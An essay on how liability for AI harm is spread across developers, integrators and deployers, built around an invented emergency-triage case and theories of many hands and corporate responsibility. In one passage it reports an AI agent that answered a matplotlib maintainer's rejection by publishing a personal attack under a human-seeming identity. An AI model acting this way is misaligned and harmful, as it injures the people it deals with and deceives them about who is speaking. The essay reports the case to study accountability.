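# How Responsibility for AI Harm Gets Lost Between Firms, and Which Liability Rules Would Restore It

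## The firms behind an AI product, and what the law needs before one must pay

An AI product usually passes through several companies before it reaches the public. One firm trains a general model, other firms adapt it to a trade such as banking or medicine, and a business or public body buys the result and uses it on people who had no say in any of this. When the product injures one of those people, they need to find a party whom a court can order to pay. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing to pay with. The claim must therefore be against a firm or a human being, and there may be many of both.

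The *developer* is the firm that trains the model. An *integrator* builds a product or service on a model that someone else trained. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product on customers, patients or applicants, and the *user* is the person in that organisation who works with it. Developers and integrators are both *vendors*. "Upstream" means nearer to the training of the model, and "downstream" means nearer to the person affected. Lawyers haven't settled on these names. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the integrator a "deployer", while in the European Union's AI Act a deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

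### A patient ranked too low

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, a step called triage, often on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Suppose a developer trains a general language model and sells access to it. An integrator uses the model to build a triage product, which a hospital buys. The product takes in the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and proposes an urgency level. A 58-year-old woman comes in with an aching jaw and nausea. She is having a heart attack, but the product proposes level 4 and the nurse confirms it. She waits three hours and is left with permanent heart damage that prompt treatment would have limited.

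The case is invented, but hospitals already use similar products. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool at three American emergency departments that shows the nurse a recommended level and an explanation within seconds, and leaves the nurse free to choose another level. After the departments adopted it, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The tool uses machine learning fitted to each site's own data. Some of the researchers work for Danaher, a diagnostics company. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) ran a cruder test on a general model. It gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the notes on pairs of children and had it pick the more urgent case. Across 228,104 visits, the model was right 73% of the time. An integrator would presumably do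 better with a stronger model and some work, but its product would still make some errors.

In the invented case each party controls something and lacks something:

| Party | Decides | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, general testing, permitted uses | The model's known weaknesses | The hospital and its patients |
| Integrator | Medical testing, warnings, what appears on the nurse's screen | Its own test results | The model's training data, the pressure on the ward |
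| Hospital (deployer) | Whether to buy, staff training, staffing levels | Its patients, its waiting times, its incidents | Test results that the vendors keep to themselves |
| Nurse (user) | The level for this patient | The patient, and the proposed level | How often the product errs on patients like this one |

Reed and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI supply chains generally, and add that some risks come only from how the parts interact, so no supplier could have found them by examining its own part. The nurse is the only person in the table who meets the patient, and a triage decision takes only three to five minutes, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

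### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion about responsibility for AI harm comes from mixing them up. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They count an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. This test is broad enough to include the developer, the integrator, the hospital, the nurse and even the company that supplies the hospital's electricity.

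A party is to blame only if it also had a real choice, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of the care that people owe each other. Accountability is the obligation to explain what happened and why, and a hospital can owe a patient that explanation even if it did nothing wrong. Reed and colleagues use the word this way. Porter and colleagues use it to mean being open to blame, but the duty to explain is the more useful sense when several firms each know part of what happened. Liability means that a court can make the party pay. An employer can be liable without being to blame, and a manager who rushed a release at the developer may deserve a lot of blame but owe the patient no compensation.

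Ordinary people, who make up American juries, don't distinguish between these. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American participants act as mock jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI, none of them in a hospital. About 36% put part of the fault on the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer. Some of the blame placed on the AI moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed it, depending on the measure. That range is very wide, and people filling in a survey alone aren't a jury. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that blame taken off the AI goes to the company behind it.

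The person nearest the accident tends to be the easiest to accuse. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, where only the safety driver bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. Writers on medical AI call a clinician in that position a "liability sink".

### What the patient has to prove

Most claims of this kind rest on negligence, which makes a party liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove a duty, a breach, causation and damage. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* points out that these elements stay the same when a machine makes the recommendation, although defendants may argue that an "advisory" tool dilutes their responsibility. The elements are harder to prove, however, against four parties than against one.

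A duty of care is a legal obligation to look out for someone else's safety. The hospital and the nurse clearly owe one to the patient. It is less clear whether the vendors do, because the patient has never dealt with them and the integrator's contractual promises are to the hospital. Bartlett (2024), in *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning*, thinks that developers are unlikely to owe patients a duty and that the healthcare provider is the likely duty holder. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that the Ministry of Justice supports and a senior judge chairs, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce's view is that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. But a developer that advertises its model to hospitals would have trouble calling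 a triage error unforeseeable.

A breach is conduct below the standard of a reasonable party in the same position, and a wrong ranking doesn't prove one. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. English courts judge clinicians by the Bolam test, which protects a decision if a responsible body of professional opinion supports it and that opinion survives logical analysis. A nurse who had four minutes and used the tool her hospital told her to use may well pass that test. She is at greater risk of being found in breach if she didn't understand the tool or accepted its outputs without checking them, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns. The hospital is at risk if it never vetted the product or trained her.

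The surgeons' white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* lists the obvious ways a vendor might breach its duty of care: validating the system poorly, or failing to warn about types of patients it was never tested on. It remains unclear how many errors amount to carelessness. Bartlett finds problems both with comparing an AI's errors to a human's and with comparing them to another AI's.

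The split between firms causes the most trouble when an injured patient has to prove causation. Under the usual "but for" test, she must show that the harm probably would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. Suppose the integrator skimped on testing and the hospital skimped on training, and that, purely for illustration, proper testing alone had a 40% chance of preventing her injury and so did proper training alone. She loses against each firm because its carelessness probably made no difference. But if both had been careful, and the two chances are independent, she would have had a 64% chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) of escaping injury. The two firms' combined carelessness therefore probably caused the damage to her heart, yet neither firm is liable under the ordinary test.

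English courts sometimes get round this by accepting proof that a breach materially contributed to the damage, and Clyde & Co report that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases. In the asbestos case *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, it was enough that the breach had materially increased the risk. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's suggestion that the opacity of AI "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way", but a patient deciding whether to sue would want something firmer.

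The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the breach. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this is hard to prove because a developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make, and a user cannot predict the steps an AI agent will take. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on injuries from software. They also think AI's opacity makes foreseeability hard to prove. Foreseeability seems easier to prove for a triage product than for a general assistant, since ranking a sick patient too low is an obvious failure.

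The vendors can also argue that the nurse's confirmation broke the chain of causation between their work and the injury. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, answer that a user's failure to step in cannot break the chain if the developer's design kept the user from seeing what the system was doing. A nurse is therefore more exposed to liability when the product gives reasons, as the one Levin and colleagues studied did, than when it shows only a number.

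Damage is comparatively easy to prove, and splitting the decision between firms hardly affects it. But the patient was already having a heart attack when she arrived, so she can claim only for the additional harm the delay caused.

### Liability without proof of the defendant's own fault

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it caused whether or not it took care. The common form is product liability, under which the patient would have to prove that the triage product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the integrator was careless. In Britain, she might not be able to use this route. Clyde & Co explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 fits software poorly unless the software comes inside a physical product, so an X-ray machine with AI in it may count as a product while a chatbot may not. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body, is reviewing the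 definition of a product.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for the wrongs of another who acts for it, typically an employee. Under this rule, the hospital pays if the nurse was negligent but not if she acted reasonably. The rule doesn't make the hospital liable for the integrator's engineers, because they don't work for it. English hospitals also have a non-delegable duty, which stays with them even when they hand the work to someone else. Clyde & Co say this duty makes a hospital trust unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the AI tool was defective.

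When several parties are liable, another rule determines how much each must pay. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer, and the integrator has gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each owes only its own share, so the patient recovers half her loss. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either the hospital or the developer, and whichever pays must try to recover the others' shares from them. Joint and several liability can be harsh. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor one 98%. The rich defendant may have to pay $99,000. A common American compromise is to apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

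### No answer, or an expensive one

Suppose the integrator's own tests had shown that the product missed heart attacks in women without chest pain, and the integrator shipped it without a warning. The patient then has a good claim against somebody, but she has to find out who. The integrator holds the test results, the hospital holds the log of what the nurse saw, and her lawyer must work out whether the error came from the tool, from the way staff used it, or from both. Deka Chambers suggest filling gaps in the evidence with expert experiments, such as running the same notes through the product again. That costs money, and it may fail if the vendor has since changed the model. Many patients would give up. Still, an answer exists, and better records or easier access to them would help patients find it.

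In other cases, no amount of evidence would help. Some of these have nothing to do with the number of firms. If everyone took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the patient, even if one company trained the model, built the product and ran the hospital. But if that single company would have been liable and none of the real firms is, dividing the work has created the gap. This happens in the example with the two 40% chances, where a single company responsible for both lapses would be liable, because the combined chance is 64%.

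Not everyone believes in such gaps. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that uncertainty has always been part of medicine and has never stopped anyone from assigning responsibility: the designer answers for the AI's design and performance, and the physician and the institution answer for its use. That seems right about who ought to answer in the triage case. But as Porter and colleagues stress, a legal duty is necessary for liability and isn't sufficient, so the patient still has to prove breach and causation against the party who held the role. Bartlett considers *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it, and concludes that the doctrine depends heavily on judges' discretion and may still leave some claimants with nothing. It also traditionally requires that the defendant controlled the thing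 that did the harm, and in the triage case four parties each controlled a part.

A non-delegable duty might do better. If a court treats the integrator's work as part of the care that the hospital owed, the hospital is liable for both lapses, as the imaginary single company was. American hospitals are already the usual target. "Right now it's the health system," Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. Even if the patient collects in full from the hospital, the integrator whose testing failed may still pay nothing. The hospital can recover from the integrator only through an indemnity clause, a contract term by which the integrator promised to cover such claims, or a contribution claim, which in England is available only against a party that was itself liable to the patient.

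## The problem of many hands

The example with the two 40% chances is a legal instance of an older puzzle that political scientists and philosophers call the problem of many hands. The problem arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to call any one of them responsible for it. The people who first described it were thinking about governments.

### From public officials to software

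The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group. Thompson rejected both and proposed asking what each official had caused and chosen.

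Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

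Ordinary software is already the work of many hands, since separate teams write separate modules and borrow others from outside. Machine learning adds more, with one group defining the task and picking the data, another training many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best score, and a third monitoring it in use. These groups often start from another company's model, which many people also helped build.

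"Bugs" are a barrier because programmers can present errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is at fault. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, since nobody expects a statistical model to be right every time. Another excuse is to blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting death that it helped cause but did not intend. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that its engineers have shown to be 94% accurate. When it misses a tumour, the engineers can say that it is performing as promised. This treats the 6% error rate as unavoidable, although people chose to release the detector with it. If someone objects that this doesn't excuse the individual error, the engineers can call the error a bug.

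Ownership without liability means a company keeps strong property rights in its software while its licence terms disclaim responsibility for harm. Cooper and colleagues add that vendors cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits, and that manufacturers blame the user, as in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Of the four barriers, only many hands requires more than one person. A lone programmer could use the other three, although all of them work better when there are more people to blame. The barriers can also change. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have dismissed discriminatory models as buggy or inevitable, but the field came to expect developers to correct them. Which errors count as unavoidable depends partly on what other people will tolerate.

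The four barriers explain why nobody accepts responsibility, but not whom anyone should have to answer to. For that, Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, regulator or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. When many hands contribute to a harm, there may be a forum willing to ask questions, but it may not know whom to summon.

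### Responsible together, but not one by one

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly in a 2015 book. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, their definition applies when "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but no individual can.

This rules out many cases that people loosely call many hands. A freak accident doesn't count, because the collective isn't responsible either. If one engineer at the integrator faked the test results and nobody can work out which one, that doesn't count either, because an individual is responsible, even if there isn't enough evidence to identify them. The philosophers Braham and van Hees also distinguish fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In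 the triage case, a tester might answer for the wrong urgency level and a hospital manager for the three-hour wait. Many AI cases are probably cases of fragmentation.

Philosophers don't agree on when it is fair to hold one person responsible, but they usually look for five conditions. The person must have the *capacity* to make moral judgments, have *helped cause* the outcome, have *known* or been in a position to know what could happen, have been *free* to act otherwise, and have *done something wrong*. Dividing the work can keep any of these conditions from being met, though some fail much more easily than others.

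Capacity is the hardest condition to dispute, because nearly everyone who works at a firm is a competent adult. It fails only where a firm has handed a step to software, such as an automatic check that approves any release whose test scores pass a threshold. Causation is easier to dispute, because if two managers each had the power to approve the release and both did, each can say that it would have gone out without their approval. Freedom fails when an engineer can object to a release date but has no power to change it.

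The knowledge condition probably fails most often. Suppose a tester knows that the triage product does badly on patients without chest pain, but believes it is going to a sports clinic. A salesperson knows that it is going to an emergency department, but has never seen the test results. Neither can foresee the harm, though anyone with both facts could. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, an article about Volkswagen, quotes van de Poel and his co-authors as saying that a harm can be foreseeable for the group when it isn't for any member.

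A product can be too dangerous even if every team that worked on it met a sensible standard. Suppose five teams each handle one stage of a product, and each stage goes wrong in 2% of cases, which is a reasonable rate for that sort of work. If the errors are independent, almost 10% of cases go wrong somewhere (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096), which may be too many for a hospital. Perhaps somebody should have set a limit for the product as a whole, but it is hard to say who was at fault if nobody had that job.

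### A release that most reviewers oppose

A group can also reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose an integrator allows a release only if the testing was adequate and the intended use is an approved one. Three reviewers disagree:

| Reviewer | Testing adequate? | Use approved? | Would release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
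| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The product ships if the firm votes on each condition separately and releases when both pass, but not if it takes a single vote on the release. The voting procedure alone accounts for the difference, since everyone holds the same views and votes honestly in both cases.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have emphasized this kind of case, which began as a puzzle about courts. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) describes three judges who must answer three questions. The defendant is liable only if all three answers are yes, and each judge says no to a different question. Every judge therefore thinks the defendant isn't liable, but a majority answers yes to each question, so the court can find the defendant liable. A firm with three release conditions could likewise ship a product that every reviewer wanted to stop.

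Someone may still be to blame. Suppose the testing was inadequate. Then A and B were wrong about it, and each of their votes was decisive, because testing passed by two to one. If they were careless, they are to blame, and there is no problem of many hands. If their mistake was reasonable, it becomes harder to blame anyone, since B also opposed the release and C was right about the testing. So the example proves that nobody can infer a firm's decision from its members' opinions, which is weaker than proving that no member is at fault. A simple fix is to ask at the end whether anyone objects to the release as a whole.

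Larger votes raise a different difficulty. If five reviewers approve the testing by four to one, no single vote decided the outcome, so none of the four who approved it is responsible under a "but for" test. List suggests the broader test of causation that Porter and colleagues use, under which all four contributed.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that people often confuse with the problem of many hands. A machine that learns after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control. Matthias argued that if responsibility requires control and foresight, neither can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. List and others add to the confusion by also using "responsibility gap" for shortfalls of responsibility in groups.

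If a single employee had the tester's facts, the salesperson's facts and the power to stop the release, the problem of many hands would disappear. Matthias's gap would remain, because it comes from the machine and not from how people divided the work. The problem of many hands can also be severe in a company that has no computers.

Van de Poel and Sand note that with new technologies, including AI, people may be unable to learn of a risk before the harm occurs. Some AI failures probably fall into Matthias's gap for this reason. But according to Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, an executive's plea of ignorance can be rejected even if the particular error was unforeseeable, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A triage vendor's plea would fail on that ground. Someone who releases a system they cannot predict also still controls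 the decision to release it.

### Holding each person to their own part

Thompson is the best-known critic of giving up too early on holding individuals responsible. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is available to everyone involved, so accepting it means that nobody was responsible for something several people did. Thompson would count an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no other action been sufficient to cause it. By this test, two managers who each approved a release both caused it, even if either approval would have been enough.

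Thompson is also suspicious of the excuse "I had no choice." Officials who say this usually mean that they didn't choose their options, but they are still responsible for the one they picked. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps identify who is responsible. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, but somebody skipped the usual safety precautions on the well.

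Investigators sometimes identify no responsible individuals because they have decided not to look for them. Thompson discusses the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report that deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". That decision was political and may have been sound, but it doesn't show whether individuals were responsible.

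Even so, Thompson concedes that after a disaster, one can sanction everyone who made a mistake and still find that the harm far exceeds their combined faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such claims of a shortfall are too hasty. One reason to doubt them is that blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two independent assassins who each fire a bullet that would have killed the mayor. Each is fully responsible, even though the other also fired.

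It seems right that everyone involved can be fully to blame, but we still need a rule for who pays, because the victim can recover her loss only once. If the triage patient's loss is $500,000, every dollar the hospital pays her reduces what she can recover from the integrator by a dollar.

Thompson's own remedy is to assign responsibility in advance. An organisation or an outside authority would appoint specific people to oversee the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. That would deal with the five teams and their 2% errors, because somebody would be in charge of the total. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, since people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

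### Holding the firm responsible

Pettit answers that the firm itself can be responsible. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry whose sinking in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, which one commentator called "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet nobody was legally responsible to an extent that matched the harm, because the law required that an individual be liable.

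List warns against holding a company responsible just because doing so would conveniently fill the gap. There may sometimes be less responsibility to assign than people would like. The case for corporate responsibility has to show that a company can bear it, which List says requires that the company be able to make moral judgments and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices.

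List first argues that firms are agents. Social scientists can't explain what firms do without treating them as having goals and beliefs, and if a good explanation requires a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. A firm that is an agent can also be a moral agent if its procedures let it weigh right and wrong. It can gather information at least as well as a person can, and if its board considered a safer option and dismissed it, the firm could have acted otherwise.

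A sceptic would object that we can explain the ferry company entirely through what its managers wanted and believed. The release vote partly answers this, because it produces a company decision that doesn't match what most of the reviewers wanted. A company might also be too disorganised to meet List's conditions, in which case the worst companies would be the least responsible. List replies that fitness to bear responsibility should be a condition of the licence, so that such a company never gets to run a ferry.

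Much of this debate may not matter to an injured person. Thompson points out that a state can fine an organisation, or make it compensate people, whether or not it is a moral agent. Courts routinely order companies to pay without deciding that question.

The more serious limitation, for AI, is that corporate responsibility does not extend beyond the corporation. The developer, the integrator and the hospital have no common board, release vote or procedure for weighing right and wrong. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that firms in such a chain may not even be aware of each other. Together they are more like a crowd of pedestrians than a ferry company. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people is not itself a bearer of responsibility in addition to its members. If that holds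 for firms too, Pettit's answer can close gaps within the integrator, but it can't make the supply chain itself responsible. A loss that falls between the firms might then not meet van de Poel's definition of a problem of many hands, because there is no responsible collective, although the patient would be no better off.

### Is accountability impossible, or only missing?

Most of these writers assume that better rules or institutions could restore accountability. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", because no one is available who can fill the role of the accountable actor.

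They began with 472 search results, which they narrowed, with some additions from citations, to 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 working on technology in its social setting. From these they drew nine categories, divided into 20 themes:

- **Structural:** responsibility spread across a network of actors; actors whom nobody can sanction; unclear or unknown rules.
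- **Technological:** systems that nobody can explain or trace; systems that can't bear moral blame; speed and change that outrun oversight.
- **Normative:** shifting blame to others; describing AI as inevitable or ungovernable; putting profit first.

The researchers also found eight links between the categories. For example, spreading work across firms makes a system harder to trace, because each firm keeps some information secret and leaves gaps in its documentation. Their framework divides the problem of many hands into diffusion within an organisation, diffusion between organisations, chains of AI agents that create further agents, and market power that shields a dominant firm. One theme, professionals' ignorance of the standards meant to guide them, appeared in 20 interview passages but in none of the papers.

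The researchers turned the themes into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. One OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions.

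That number overstates the problem. Three of the questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. Under the researchers' own view of AI, any system, even a harmless one, would fail all three. They also chose a system they acknowledge is unusually autonomous, and worked from three public sources. The interviews came from a broader project and weren't designed to test these conditions. The study is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often accountability fails.

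It also doesn't show that accountability for AI harm is impossible. "Regardless of effort" means regardless of effort under the current arrangement, which people can change. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum. Clearer job allocation can fix some of them, while others need new laws or different incentives. Nissenbaum's four barriers all fall in the part of the continuum that people could resolve, at least in principle. No reform can make an AI system suffer punishment or feel remorse, but the bullet in Nissenbaum's example couldn't do either, and people still accept that a shooting has a culprit.

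In the matplotlib case, a person had started the agent, but nobody could be held accountable because nobody could find that person. A rule tying every agent to a registered operator would have helped. The researchers say that when no one is at fault, or fault cannot be traced, the law can still hold humans liable. They expect those who benefit from the present arrangements to resist such reforms.

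## How a chain of suppliers separates control, knowledge and legal exposure

For over a week, nobody could find the person behind the matplotlib agent. Firms in a commercial supply chain are usually easier to find because each has a contract with its neighbours, but the firm that could have fixed the product often isn't the one that pays for the harm. The developer controls the model, while the deployer knows how people use it. The contracts between them then tend to shift legal exposure to whichever firm bargains worst.

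### Control stays upstream

A software company in the mid-1990s typically sold disks. It kept the copyright, but it couldn't change the copy on a customer's computer. AI companies mostly sell access, as Cobbe and colleagues explain. The model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the integrator's product sends it requests over the internet. The developer can update the model, change the terms or withdraw the service long after the integrator has built a product on it. Unless the developer lets customers stay on an old version, a triage integrator could test its product thoroughly in March and be selling one that behaves differently by June.

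The integrator usually can't respond by threatening to leave. A large developer has many customers and depends little on any one of them, but a customer may depend on the developer for its product's main function. Switching can involve retraining and re-evaluating models, rebuilding tools and retraining staff, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that because there are so few developers to choose from, they face little market pressure to offer fairer liability clauses.

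*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) examines how concentrated the industry is. The researchers started with 36 providers of large models and searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties, such as investments, partnerships and sales of computing power. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80% of the established ties between companies, and about 85% of those that concerned AI models. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, they confirmed every detail of 45, found a mistake in one, and could not check the sources for the other four.

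Every search started from one of 36 firms, which guarantees those firms many ties, so the method probably exaggerates the concentration. But the map counts all relationships equally, whatever their size, and the researchers think that weighting firms by revenue would show even more concentration. The map also relies on public documents, so it would miss most ordinary purchases, such as a hospital buying a triage product. It is decent evidence that many firms depend on a few, but it doesn't show what their contracts contain.

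### Knowledge of the use stays downstream

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see who else is in its supply chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. In Cen and colleagues' map, for example, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A company that bought a service from ByteDance might not know that OpenAI was involved.

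The chain can also change from one use to the next. A service that detects a face in a video might pass the image to another company's recognition service, which might trigger a third company's alert system. Which companies take part depends on what the camera recorded.

Assessing risk requires knowing both how the developer built the model and how the deployer uses it. Cobbe and colleagues think that in many cases no firm knows or controls enough of both. Even a supplier that knows about a risk may not tell the other firms, and Reed and colleagues think the usual reason is commercial confidentiality.

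Firms could avoid some of this ignorance, though. When the triage product runs on the developer's servers, the nurse's notes pass through them. The developer could find out whether hospitals are using its model by asking its customers, or by looking at the traffic where privacy rules and contracts allow. Cobbe and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, and automated monitoring for misuse, though they expect monitoring to reveal only a step or two of the chain. When they wrote in 2023, sellers of AI services made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. Their analysis is legal and economic, and they didn't measure how much of the chain firms can actually see.

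Hopkins and colleagues use a hypothetical hospital to show how seeing only part of a supply chain makes a fault harder to fix. A patient-records platform connects the hospital to two AI products from different companies. One transcribes doctors' speech, and the other estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognizing some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter the patient records, the sepsis scores become less accurate, and doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Its maker loses revenue and may not know that the transcription company exists.

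The researchers distinguish four responses to a harm. *Recourse* stops it, *repair* corrects it, *reparation* compensates for it, and *prevention* keeps it from happening. Each response has to be achievable, and the firms involved have to agree to it or have no choice. They then compare three ways of organising the market:

- **Many independent firms.** The hospital can easily switch to another sepsis product, but the new one may fail in the same way if it reads the same transcripts.
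- **One firm owns the whole chain.** It can see every part, so repair is easier. But the hospital can't reject only the faulty part, and the firm has little reason to admit fault.
- **One firm owns both models, and the records platform is independent.** The platform can observe both the changes to the models and their effects in hospitals, so it may be able to catch a harmful update early.

There are no data behind this comparison. But it is a good reason to doubt that merging the firms would automatically help patients.

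All of this would matter less if engineers routinely asked what happens further down the chain. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, most of them for about an hour. They recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals. The participants, all but one of them men, came from four continents and included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers.

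The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was someone else's job. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built translation demos from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for the components and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further downstream, a technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

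Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity is normally good engineering, but it also encourages programmers to treat the people affected by the other parts as outside their job. Growth makes this worse. One participant knew all his current clients but expected that it would be hard to track what 10,000 clients did.

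Some engineers did act on their concerns. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition. Another was asked to track garment workers' movements and kept postponing the project until the client went away.

We can't estimate how common these attitudes are from a sample of 27 recruited in this way. The study also didn't compare these engineers with ones who build a whole product themselves, who might make excuses too. So the interviews are good evidence of how engineers in a supply chain reason about harm, but weaker evidence that modular work causes them to reason that way.

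### Contracts move the exposure

A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product. A vendor that supplies its product "as is" *disclaims* its warranties, so the buyer generally can't sue for breach of contract just because the product works badly. A *liability cap* limits how much the vendor can owe the buyer, often to the fees the buyer paid over the previous year. A *use restriction* forbids certain uses, so a buyer who ignores it breaches the contract.

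Smaller customers rarely get to negotiate any of these terms. Cobbe and colleagues describe the typical contract for an AI service as "take-it-or-leave-it".

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern businesses' access to its models. A May 2026 version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, requires the customer to indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims "related to" the customer's inputs, or to use of the service "in violation of the Usage Policy". Suppose the developer in the triage case had the same clause in its contract with the integrator, and the patient sued the developer. If the product's use broke the developer's policy, the integrator would have to cover any damages the developer owed. The developer might also argue that the claim is "related to" an input, the nurse's notes. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, as covering disputes about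 the data itself, but the integrator would have to pay lawyers to argue for that reading.

Anthropic's consumer terms have made customers "responsible for all activity under the account". If a customer runs an AI agent through the account, that activity could include actions the customer never asked for.

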